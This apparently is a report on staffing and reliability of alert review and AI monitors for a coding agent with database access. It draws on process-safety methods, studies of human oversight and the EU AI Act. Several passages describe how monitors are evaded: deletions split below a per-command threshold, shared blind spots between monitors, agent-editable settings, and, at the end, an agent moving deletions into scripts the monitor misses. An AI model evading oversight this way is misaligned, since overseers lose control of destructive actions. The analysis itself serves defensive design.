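A trigger that looks at one event at a time can miss a large harm made up of small ones. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in rules for reporting AI incidents to authorities in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention and applied them to ten documented incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents required escalation, two required a lower-level alert, and three required no international response.

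Some of the criteria work like the crane alarm. If an AI system has helped someone develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or its developer has lost control of it, the incident goes straight to escalation without anyone first confirming harm. This approach is based on the World Health Organization's rule that even a single case of smallpox requires notification. By contrast, California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage.

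Another criterion groups incidents that share a cause and assesses their combined harm. In one test case, users had Grok, xAI's chatbot, make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rank as a moderate harm, at 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but the researchers rated the combined harm at 4 or 5. They found no provision in SB 53 for combining incidents, whereas EU rules require financial firms to add up computer incidents with the same root cause.

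The grouping criterion caught the Grok case, but applying it took more judgement than a fixed trigger should require. Escalation on severity requires a score of at least 4. Gomez and colleagues report that the case met this threshold, but also that it never reached 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's definitions. It scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining scores, so someone had to judge that the total was severe. The same people wrote and applied the criteria, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results.

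The criteria excluded an incident in which escalation failed. OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. The framework covers only harm that AI helped to cause, and in this case the AI system was a possible source of warning. A company that copied these criteria would therefore have no trigger for responding to failures of its own escalation path.

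Ongoing harm is even harder to fit into a list of incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger that fired whenever such cases existed would never switch off. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the normal level and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. They note that this requires agreed definitions and far more data than anyone outside the AI companies has.

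If the database company's monitor flagged only commands that delete more than 1,000 records, an agent could delete 900 in each of 500 sessions, or 450,000 in total, without raising an alert. The company can avoid this simple version of the problem by adding a second trigger based on the day's total across all sessions.

The company can also use the number of confirmed deletions to decide when to halt all its agents. With holds in place, the main remaining danger is the deletions that the monitor misses, normally one for every nine it flags. An hour's halt costs 500,000, so it pays off if it prevents more than half a missed deletion on average, which corresponds to more than 4.5 flagged deletions an hour. The company could prescribe a halt whenever engineers confirm five in an hour. At the usual rate of nine a day, this would happen by chance only about once in two and a half years, so five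 in an hour probably means that something has changed. The trigger would fail if the same change also made deletions harder for the monitor to recognise, because the confirmed count could then stay low while the losses grew.

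## Can human reviewers handle the alerts that reach them?

An escalation path that ends with an engineer works only if the engineer has time to read the alert. The monitor in the example raises about 1,009 alerts a day. If each takes 5 minutes to check, the daily work is:

1,009 × 5 minutes = 5,045 minutes, or about 84 hours

That is enough work for between ten and eleven full-time reviewers working 8-hour shifts without a break. Because the agents also run at weekends, the company would need about 15 employees to fill those shifts.

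If only three reviewers are available each day, they have 24 hours of review time between them, so they must either leave most alerts unread or hurry through all of them.

| Reviewers | Alerts read | Time per alert | Real deletions among the alerts read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten to eleven | 1,009 | 5 minutes | 9 |
| Three, reading carefully | 288 | 5 minutes | 2.6 on average |
| Three, reading everything | 1,009 | 86 seconds | 9 |

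The figure of 2.6 assumes that the three reviewers pick alerts at random. Reviewers who read carefully then reach only 29% of the real deletions, so hurrying is better if they can still recognise more than 29% of them at 86 seconds per alert.

Without a hold, most deletions have already run by the time anyone reads about them, and three careful reviewers would leave about six deletions a day unread. With a hold, the system refuses any command that nobody has cleared within 2 hours, so the unread deletions never run. But it also refuses about 715 harmless commands a day. The developers waiting on those commands will complain, and the quickest way for reviewers to satisfy them is to clear commands without reading them properly.

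### How many alarms can one person handle?

Process plants have benchmarks for how many alarms an operator should receive. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects them from two standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, and from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users. The target is an average of about one alarm every 10 minutes for each operator console, because operators need roughly that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover. An average of more than two alarms every 10 minutes counts as poor.

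An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive within 10 minutes, and ends when fewer than five arrive within 10 minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in a flood.

If the company had one engineer on duty around the clock, seven alerts would arrive every 10 minutes, or about 1,000 a day. Emerson, a maker of control systems, gives an example of a plant that aims for fewer than 288 alarms per operator a day and takes action above 432. The company's total is more than twice that action limit. In the two busy hours imagined earlier, when 120 sessions finish every minute, about 12 alerts would arrive every 10 minutes, so the engineer would spend 8% of the day in a flood.

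The benchmarks come from large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. A software engineer can perhaps dismiss an obvious false alert in 20 seconds, whereas a plant operator has to wait for a temperature to fall. But *Chemical Engineering*'s *Facts at your Fingertips* warns that people can keep up with 10 alarms in 10 minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple. An alert is rarely simple when it concerns a long session in which an agent has given plausible reasons for its work.

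Alarms can also arrive much faster in an emergency than the average rate suggests. In the 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, states that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut, and the screens gave no overview of the process.

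An AI company could face a similar flood of alerts after a faulty update, because hundreds of agents would start making the same mistake at once. Reviewers would then have the least time to check each alert on the day with the most real alerts.

### Habituation and automation bias

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps turning out to mean nothing, which psychologists call habituation. Even in a fully staffed team, each of the company's reviewers would read 96 alerts a shift. On average, fewer than one of those alerts would be for a real deletion, and about four shifts in ten would have none.

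An article on alarm response from AIChE, the chemical engineers' institute to which CCPS belongs, puts the limit far lower. It claims, without citing a study, that operators stop relying on an alarm system once 25% of its alarms are false. More than 99% of the company's alerts are false. The article treats ignoring an unreliable system as rational because every response takes time from other work, and it concludes that neither training nor discipline will change the behaviour while the false alarms continue.

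Clinicians often override software warnings about dangerous combinations of drugs. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96% across healthcare systems, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 warnings at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which physicians overrode 6,551, or about 92%.

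A doctor can override an alert and still heed its warning. Physicians in the Saudi hospital most often explained their overrides by saying they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). Some no doubt did, but others may have picked a reason just to close the alert quickly. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, leading clinicians to overlook alerts that could have prevented harm.

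High override rates are not inevitable. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that appear only for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. The setting matters as well as the warning, since the rate was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine.

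In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who work with AI agents recall becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar permission prompts, especially under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

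Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports instead of looking for independent evidence. Unlike a habituated reviewer, who barely reads the alert, a reviewer with automation bias may read all of it and still wrongly believe part of it, such as the agent's own explanation that it is clearing a test copy.

### Experiments on people who supervise agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but violated one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

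Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Part of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the figures do not prove that slower reading finds more defects. Still, 86 seconds per alert looks optimistic by comparison. Passing checks seem to reassure professionals too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

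In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a Microsoft-led team (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) ran three studies of 12 people each to test whether a better display would help people oversee an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants and the agent together got the cost of annual aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve attempts. One participant, who had asked for a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed the entry, although the basket contained only two.

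The team then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study could easily have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but a company should not assume that a clearer interface makes its reviewers more reliable.

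Supervision can still help. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands but stopped some. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance through hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, largely because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

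None of these experiments reproduces a queue of a thousand alerts, and their conditions are probably easier for the reviewer. Two-thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a defect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on permission decisions, 7 of the 18 actions each participant judged went beyond what the task required. The company's reviewers would see one real deletion in every 112 alerts, so they would have much less reason to expect the next alert to be real.

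### What a reviewer needs, and what EU law requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains where such reviews break down, using a framework of three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening. Applying the framework to the company's reviewers produces a fairly concrete list of possible failures.

| Condition | What it means for the reviewer | How it could fail |
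| --- | --- | --- |
| Information is available | The alert shows which database the command would reach | The address is in another system |
| The reviewer detects it | The address stands out on the screen | It is on line 400 of the session log |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | The reviewer knows that the address belongs to the live database | The name resembles that of the test copy |
| The reviewer is able to act | The reviewer has the authority, skill and willingness to refuse | A manager measures how quickly reviewers clear the queue |
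| The intervention is feasible | Refusing takes one click and breaks nothing | The agent is halfway through a migration |

Staffing affects nearly every row, because a hurried reviewer is less likely to find the address, think about it or question a colleague's deadline. Willingness is easy to overlook because an organisation chart shows who has authority but not whether they dare to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. They add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that badly designed oversight can leave someone responsible for preventing harm but without the power to do so.

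The framework came out of a research seminar, and its creators tried it on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control. It helped expose gaps, such as the risk in the hiring case that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. The creators did not measure whether organisations that meet the framework's conditions prevent more harm.

The framework is partly a response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

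- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

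A coding agent that maintains a company's own database probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. Even where Article 14 applies, it sets no maximum number of alerts per person and no minimum time for each. A provider could build a good stop button, and a customer could still give one employee a thousand alerts a day. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Understaffing would be hard to reconcile with "support".

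### People as the ultimate barrier

Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, who work on safety at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025) that proposals for managing AI risk depend too heavily on users and operators "as the ultimate barrier" and assume that meaningful human control is possible. They say AI developers rarely examine whether a person could do this job in the place where the system will run. They still accept people as part of a barrier, since Equinor itself counts operators' safety-critical tasks as barrier elements.

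The workload figures support them, but people can also recognise false alerts that the monitor cannot. An engineer who knows that a colleague scheduled a clean-up, for example, can dismiss the resulting alert at once. AIChE's article describes confirming whether an alarm is true as a key skill of plant operators, who check it against other readings. A low-flow alarm, for instance, should agree with the levels in neighbouring vessels.

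With a hold in place, the company could block all nine deletions without any reviewers by automatically refusing every flagged command. The reviewers' main contribution is to release the 1,000 harmless commands, and each real deletion they release by mistake reduces the protection that the monitor and the hold would have given. Flagged commands should therefore stay blocked unless a person justifies releasing them.

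People can also notice harm that nobody foresaw. For example, a reviewer who opens a session to check a suspected deletion might see that the agent has copied customer records to a public folder. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that users often changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working, so no fixed rule could have judged the results for them. But a reviewer who opens only flagged sessions will find unforeseen harm only if the monitor flags something else in the same session.

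### Which changes help?

Reducing false alerts probably helps most, because it lightens reviewers' workload and gives them more reason to pay attention. Industrial plants do this through alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews the alarms and keeps only those that require a response. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the "bad actors", the few alarms that account for much of the total. The database company might find that one nightly clean-up job causes 200 alerts, and move that job to an account that cannot reach the live database.

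During an alarm flood, AIChE's article recommends temporarily suppressing low-priority alarms automatically, which cuts the number of alarms by about 80% if the plant has prioritized them well. If the company could remove 80% of its false alerts without losing a real one, 209 alerts would remain, and one in 23 would be real instead of one in 112. At 5 minutes each, they would take 17.4 hours to review, which three reviewers could manage.

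The filter may also dismiss real alerts. The commands in those alerts would then run, whereas commands in unread alerts stay on hold. If the filter wrongly dismissed one of the nine deletions each day, two a day would reach the database instead of one. The company should therefore test the filter with planted deletions, as it tests the monitor, and during a flood of alerts should keep dismissed commands on hold until someone has time to review them.

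*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an encouraging case at an academic medical centre. Doctors there received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria for alerts, which cut their number by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept them.

Choosing which actions need a person's approval has a similar effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared designs for approving agents' actions and found that only one, screening actions by risk and asking about the dangerous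 ones, promised both low fatigue and high security. It reported in May 2026 that no product used this design. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code comes fairly close.

The obvious way to handle the remaining alerts is to hire the seven or eight reviewers the company lacks, which it could easily afford on the costs assumed earlier. It should schedule them for the busy hours and assign each alert to one named person to avoid the problem in the hiring case.

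Practice and feedback may also help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. Participants' confidence did not become more accurate, which means the company cannot rely on reviewers to know when they need a second opinion.

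The company can plant test cases to measure how well the reviewers are doing. Suppose it adds 11 harmless imitation deletions a day, about one for each reviewer's shift. Checking them takes 55 minutes a day, which adds 1% to the reviewers' work. If reviewers refuse 297 of the 330 commands planted over 30 days, their true refusal rate for commands like these is probably between 86% and 93%.

Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, but this effect could be short-lived. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the researchers found no difference when they compared all the silent defects before and after the visible failures. If the effect is real, one planted deletion at the start of a shift will not keep reviewers alert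 until the end. It would be better for the company to spread planted deletions unpredictably across the day and make them look real, because reviewers who learn to recognise the tests will catch those and still miss real deletions.

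## How much protection do one or several monitors give?

The monitor in the example flags nine of every ten deletion commands, but the customer records are saved only if someone also judges the alert correctly and stops the command in time. Engineers estimate the protection from the whole sequence by multiplying probabilities. They use the same method for several barriers in a row, where the result depends heavily on whether the barriers fail together.

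### Layers of protection analysis

In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst estimates how often the cause of an accident occurs and multiplies this frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD):

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

A layer with a PFD of 0.1 fails on one demand in ten, so it reduces risk tenfold. The analyst may also include conditional modifiers, such as the chance that escaped petrol vapour ignites. AIChE's *overview of conditional modifiers* defines them as probabilities that generally concern what happens after a release of hazardous material or energy.

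Suppose a fuel depot fills a tank 100 times a year, and the operator forgets to stop the flow in one of every 1,000 fills. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group, multiplies such figures to get how often the error happens, here 0.1 times a year. If a second operator's response to an alarm has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 and an automatic shutdown has a PFD of 0.01, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

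The analyst compares this result with the limits in the Leadership Group's risk table. Under that table, a scenario that could kill one person is broadly acceptable if it happens less than once in 100,000 years. For a scenario that could kill 11 to 50 people, the limit is once in 10 million years. If every overflow caused a fatal explosion, the depot would exceed both limits.

The database company faces ten deletion commands a day, or 3,650 a year, which is far more demands than the depot faces. HSE uses PFD for safety systems that have to act no more than once a year, and failures per hour for those that act more often. A tenfold reduction would still let one deletion command through every day, and a 100-fold reduction would let one through every ten days. To lose the table only once in ten years, the company would need a 36,500-fold reduction.

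### What credit does a person earn?

INERIS reproduces three failure probabilities from the 2005 French edition of IEC 61511:

| Situation | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Action by a trained person who is not under stress | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Action by a person under stress | 0.5 to 1 |

INERIS warns that these values do not account for the task or working conditions. Its own lower limit for people is 0.01, matching the 100-fold maximum mentioned earlier. HSE's figures are similar. It assumes 0.1 for an operator in a well-designed system, and accepts 0.01 at best if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them.

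According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give operators' alarm responses no credit for reducing risk, while others allow a 100-fold reduction. Guidance for French inspectors normally limits the operator running the process to a tenfold reduction and reserves 100-fold for a check by a third party. INERIS allows 100-fold without a third party if the working conditions are good enough.

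INERIS expresses the credit as a confidence level, where 2 means a 100-fold reduction, 1 means a tenfold reduction and 0 means none. The analyst starts at level 2 and deducts up to two levels for each step of the response.

| Step | No deduction | One level | Two levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The alarm stands out and the person is free to respond | The alarm competes with a few other signals or tasks | Other signals bury the alarm, or the person is often absent or busy |
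| Diagnosis | The information is clear and the instructions explicit | The person has to process the information or interpret general rules | The information is ambiguous or the rules rarely fit |
| Action | The task is simple and the stress acceptable | The task is fairly demanding or the stress tolerable | The task is very demanding or the stress severe |

The company's reviewers would lose two levels at the first step because each day's nine real alerts are hard to find among 1,000 false ones. Their response would therefore earn no credit, no matter how clear the instructions or how simple the button. Reducing false alerts could restore some credit.

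When a barrier combines people and equipment, INERIS gives it the lower of their two confidence levels. This rule can overstate the barrier's protection. If the equipment and the person each fail 9% of the time, both have level 1, but the barrier works only 0.91 × 0.91 = 83% of the time. It therefore reduces risk less than sixfold, although the rule counts it as a tenfold reduction.

### How reliable are the numbers?

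INERIS describes an exercise that began in 1985, in which 15 teams from 11 countries estimated the probability of human failure in the same sequence of events at a nuclear site. The methods were hard to apply, and the results depended on the experts' judgement. INERIS's own method leaves out influences such as a company's safety culture and people's confidence in procedures, which INERIS says can sometimes matter more than the factors the method scores.

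Drills provide better evidence, but only if there are enough of them. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) counts 98 passes across 12 different responses in the alarm drills described earlier. Pooled, these passes suggest with 95% confidence that the failure rate in drills is no more than about 3%, or 6% after doubling it to allow for stress. But the sites tested some responses only five times, and five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The drills therefore support the usual value of 0.1 only if the responses are similar enough to pool.

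For plants without drill data, Bridges and colleagues start with an error rate of 0.0008 and multiply it by factors for conditions such as stress, fatigue and poor procedures. They also include a practice factor, where *n* is the number of times a year that a person responds to the alarm, including drills:

practice factor = (250 ÷ *n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n* ÷ 1,000)²

With one response a year, the factor is about 27, which raises the error rate to about 2% even if all other conditions are good. The second term makes the error rate rise again when the response becomes very frequent. A reviewer who reads 96 alerts a shift for 220 shifts a year responds about 21,000 times. The formula would give this reviewer an error rate of about 14%, too high for any credit. This figure fits the evidence on habituation, but it is only suggestive because the formula was not designed for software reviewers.

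Bad inputs are common in practice. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven analyses from British fuel storage sites in detail. Most used some inappropriate or highly uncertain data. Some split the cause of an accident into several parts and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, which could make the accident look unrealistically rare. Only one included a sensitivity study, which shows how the result changes when an input changes, and that study varied only one input.

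### The chain from monitor to stop

For the coding agent, suppose a flagged command waits ten minutes and then runs unless the engineer has refused it. The monitor flags 90% of deletion commands. The engineer reaches the right decision on 90% of those, and acts on it within ten minutes in 80% of the remaining cases. The barrier works only if all three steps succeed:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648

It therefore stops about 65% of deletion commands and misses 35%, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 2.8 (1 ÷ 0.352). Between three and four of the day's ten deletions reach the database.

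Improving only one of the three percentages would not reduce risk tenfold. The barrier would reduce risk 3.6-fold with a perfect monitor, and 5.3-fold with an engineer who always acted in time. For a tenfold reduction, three equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 96.5% of the time, because 0.965 × 0.965 × 0.965 ≈ 0.9. For a 100-fold reduction, each would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

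The calculation is exact only if each percentage refers to cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. A company can easily get this wrong by testing its engineers on obvious deletions and then applying their success rate to the more confusing ones that the monitor flags in practice. *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* similarly questions whether plants do enough to ensure that an alarm response succeeds 90% of the time. The instrument has to work, the alarm has to be enabled, and the operator has to know what to do. Sometimes two operators both have to respond correctly.

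The company can run its own sensitivity study. If recall were only 83%, correct decisions 80% and timely action 70%, the barrier would reduce risk 1.9-fold. With 94%, 95% and 90%, the reduction would be 5.1-fold. The exact figure is uncertain, but the reduction is well below tenfold in both cases.

Changing what happens after ten minutes is more useful than refining the estimates. If the system holds a flagged command until the engineer releases it, the barrier fails only when the monitor misses the command or the engineer wrongly releases it. The barrier then works 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and reduces risk 5.3-fold. Automatically refusing every flagged command, including harmless ones, would reduce risk tenfold.

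Some engineered measures get much more credit than a person's response. Bridges and colleagues give a PFD of 0.01 to a captive key, a lock that prevents workers from operating one valve until they have put another in the right position. The software equivalent might be a system that issues the password for deleting live data only after confirming that a fresh backup exists. They give 0.001 to a swing elbow, a piece of pipe that can connect to only one line at a time. An account that cannot reach the live database works similarly.

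### What does a second monitor add?

The company might add a second monitor that also misses 10% of deletion commands. If the misses were independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of deletion commands would get past both monitors. But similar monitors tend to miss the same commands, so the actual share would probably be higher.

Engineers often describe this dependence with a beta factor, *β*, the share of each monitor's failures that have a cause in common with the other's. If each monitor fails with probability *Q*, the chance that both fail is approximately:

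*βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)²

The first term covers causes that defeat both monitors together, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If 30% of each monitor's misses share a cause, the result is:

0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 ≈ 3.5%

The table shows how quickly shared causes use up the benefit of the second monitor.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Commands both monitors miss | Reduction by the monitors alone | Missed commands a year |
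| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0% | 100-fold | 37 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 55-fold | 66 |
| 30% | 3.5% | 29-fold | 127 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 19-fold | 192 |
| 100% | 10% | 10-fold | 365 |

A third monitor with the same common causes would add very little. With *β* at 30%, all three would miss about 3.03% of commands, because the common causes alone account for 3%. The company could not get more than a 33-fold reduction, however many such monitors it bought.

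A weaker second monitor can therefore add more protection than a stronger one if it fails for different reasons from the first. If the first monitor missed 10% of commands and the second independently missed 20%, both would miss only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, compared with 3.5% for two stronger monitors that share 30% of their misses.

The second monitor also adds false alerts. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless sessions and their false alerts rarely coincide, reviewers receive almost 2,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. If the extra alerts make reviewers less careful, that could cancel the gain in recall.

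### Causes that monitors share

HSE recommends defences against common cause failure in industrial protection systems, including different technologies or manufacturers, physical separation and independent power supplies. AI monitors need comparable defences, but their shared dependencies are often harder to identify than a shared cable or pump.

| Shared cause | How it can defeat both monitors | What could separate them |
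| --- | --- | --- |
| The same base model | Both accept the agent's claim that it is using the test copy | A fixed rule that checks the database address |
| The same log feed | A logging fault hides a session from both | A second monitor that reads the database's own records |
| The same threshold policy | An engineer raises both thresholds to reduce alerts | Different owners, who approve changes separately |
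| The same reviewer | One tired person releases a command that both flagged | A second reviewer who decides independently |
| Settings that the agent can change | One edit disables both | Settings that the agent's account cannot edit |

The case in the first row is easy to overlook because companies sell monitors under different names. Two products may send their requests to the same underlying model with slightly different instructions. An architecture diagram would then show two monitors, even though both rely on the same model's judgement.

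Even monitors built on different models may make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

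*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. When language models judged other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves. This is a particular concern if a company uses the same model for its agent and its monitor, because the monitor may accept the agent's mistaken reasoning.

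These results do not provide a value for *β*, which depends on how often two models are wrong about the same case. The 60% describes which wrong answer they choose once both are wrong. Both studies also predate the models that companies now use as monitors.

The company can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same planted deletion commands and counting those that both miss. Among 1,000 commands, it should expect about 10 joint misses if the monitors are independent, and about 35 if 30% of their misses share a cause. With only 100 commands, it would expect about one joint miss in the first case and three to four in the second, which is too small a difference to reliably tell the cases apart. The test should also include the log feed and the reviewers, because comparing only the models' answers would not detect the other shared causes.

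Controls that depend on people can also share causes of failure. McLeod points out that one person's fatigue or distraction can defeat several controls that depend on that person. Assigning the controls to different people does not remove pressures that affect everyone, such as bonuses that reward delivery even when staff have cut corners. Gradual drift in an organisation can also weaken several controls together.

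### Why several alerts usually count as one response

If both monitors call the same engineer, the company has added a detector but not a second barrier. Someone who treated the two alerts as separate barriers would multiply the failure probability of the whole chain by itself:

0.352 × 0.352 = 0.124, or an eightfold reduction

In fact, only detection improves. With 30% of misses sharing a cause, at least one monitor flags 96.5% of deletion commands, and the engineer's performance stays the same:

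0.965 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.695

With two monitors, the barrier fails 30.5% of the time and reduces risk 3.3-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for one monitor. Even if the monitors never missed anything, the engineer's mistakes and delays would limit the reduction to 3.6-fold.

To avoid this error, process safety analysts usually credit only one operator response per scenario. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* explains that several alarms for the same event deserve a single credit because there is normally one operator and one control screen. Similarly, when two human barriers have the same safety function and share a person, a valve or a means of communication, INERIS allows the analyst to count only the one with the lower confidence level.

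As in the case of the operator who falls ill, a person whose mistake started the problem usually gets no credit for correcting it. Bridges and colleagues point out that overload or faulty instructions can also persist until the alarm sounds. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, adds three cases in which HSE would refuse to credit an operator's response as an independent layer:

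- the operator's action uses the same valve or other final device as another layer
- the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm
- the operator has other demands on their time

The third case would rule out an engineer on duty who also writes code, answers customers' questions or handles alerts from other systems.

The one-response rule has exceptions. Petro Solutions would consider extra credit for a local alarm with a fully independent operator in the field. For the company, the equivalent would be a database administrator who gets an alert from the database itself, by a separate route, and can block the deletion without the agent team's tools. If the administrator acts only after the engineer has failed, INERIS requires the analyst to add the two response times, and the total must fit within the time available.

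The Leadership Group's report allows a barrier to share some elements with the ordinary control system, but credits it with at most a tenfold risk reduction and requires evidence that it is sufficiently independent. For example, if a tank's gauge fails, the operator who normally controls the filling may still get credit for responding to a separate high-level alarm. That response may get no credit if the problem arose because the same operator forgot to stop the filling.

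INERIS also allows credit for both a check before a dangerous activity and a response after something has gone wrong when the same person does both, because the two tasks are quite distinct. This exception is less convincing for the coding agent. An engineer who approves a migration believing that it concerns the test copy may later release the deletion command because of the same belief. The company should credit both steps only if the second gives the engineer new evidence, such as the address of the database that the command would reach.

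INERIS is more cautious about repeated checks before an activity. In its example, a production operator measures the acidity of a mixture before a chemical reaction starts, and the company's laboratory then checks it. The second check raises the confidence level by only one, to a maximum of 3, because colleagues who trust each other may come to informal arrangements. Two reviewers of the same deletion command could likewise each approve it quickly because the other is also supposed to look.

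### When the system adapts to the monitor

A failure probability measured in tests holds only while real cases resemble the test cases. A relief valve that fails one time in 100 will keep failing at that rate if the company maintains it, because pressure does not adapt to the valve. But an AI system can change its behaviour in response to a monitor, so the monitor may fail at a different rate in use than it did in tests.

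Suppose the monitor catches every deletion command the agent issues directly and misses every one inside a script. If one deletion in ten is inside a script, recall is 90%. If the agent starts putting all its deletions in scripts, recall falls to zero, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

This can happen even if the agent intends no harm. It may be trying to finish its task and find that scripts get past the monitor more often than direct commands. Training can have the same effect if it rewards completed tasks and the monitor blocks only some of the ways to complete them.

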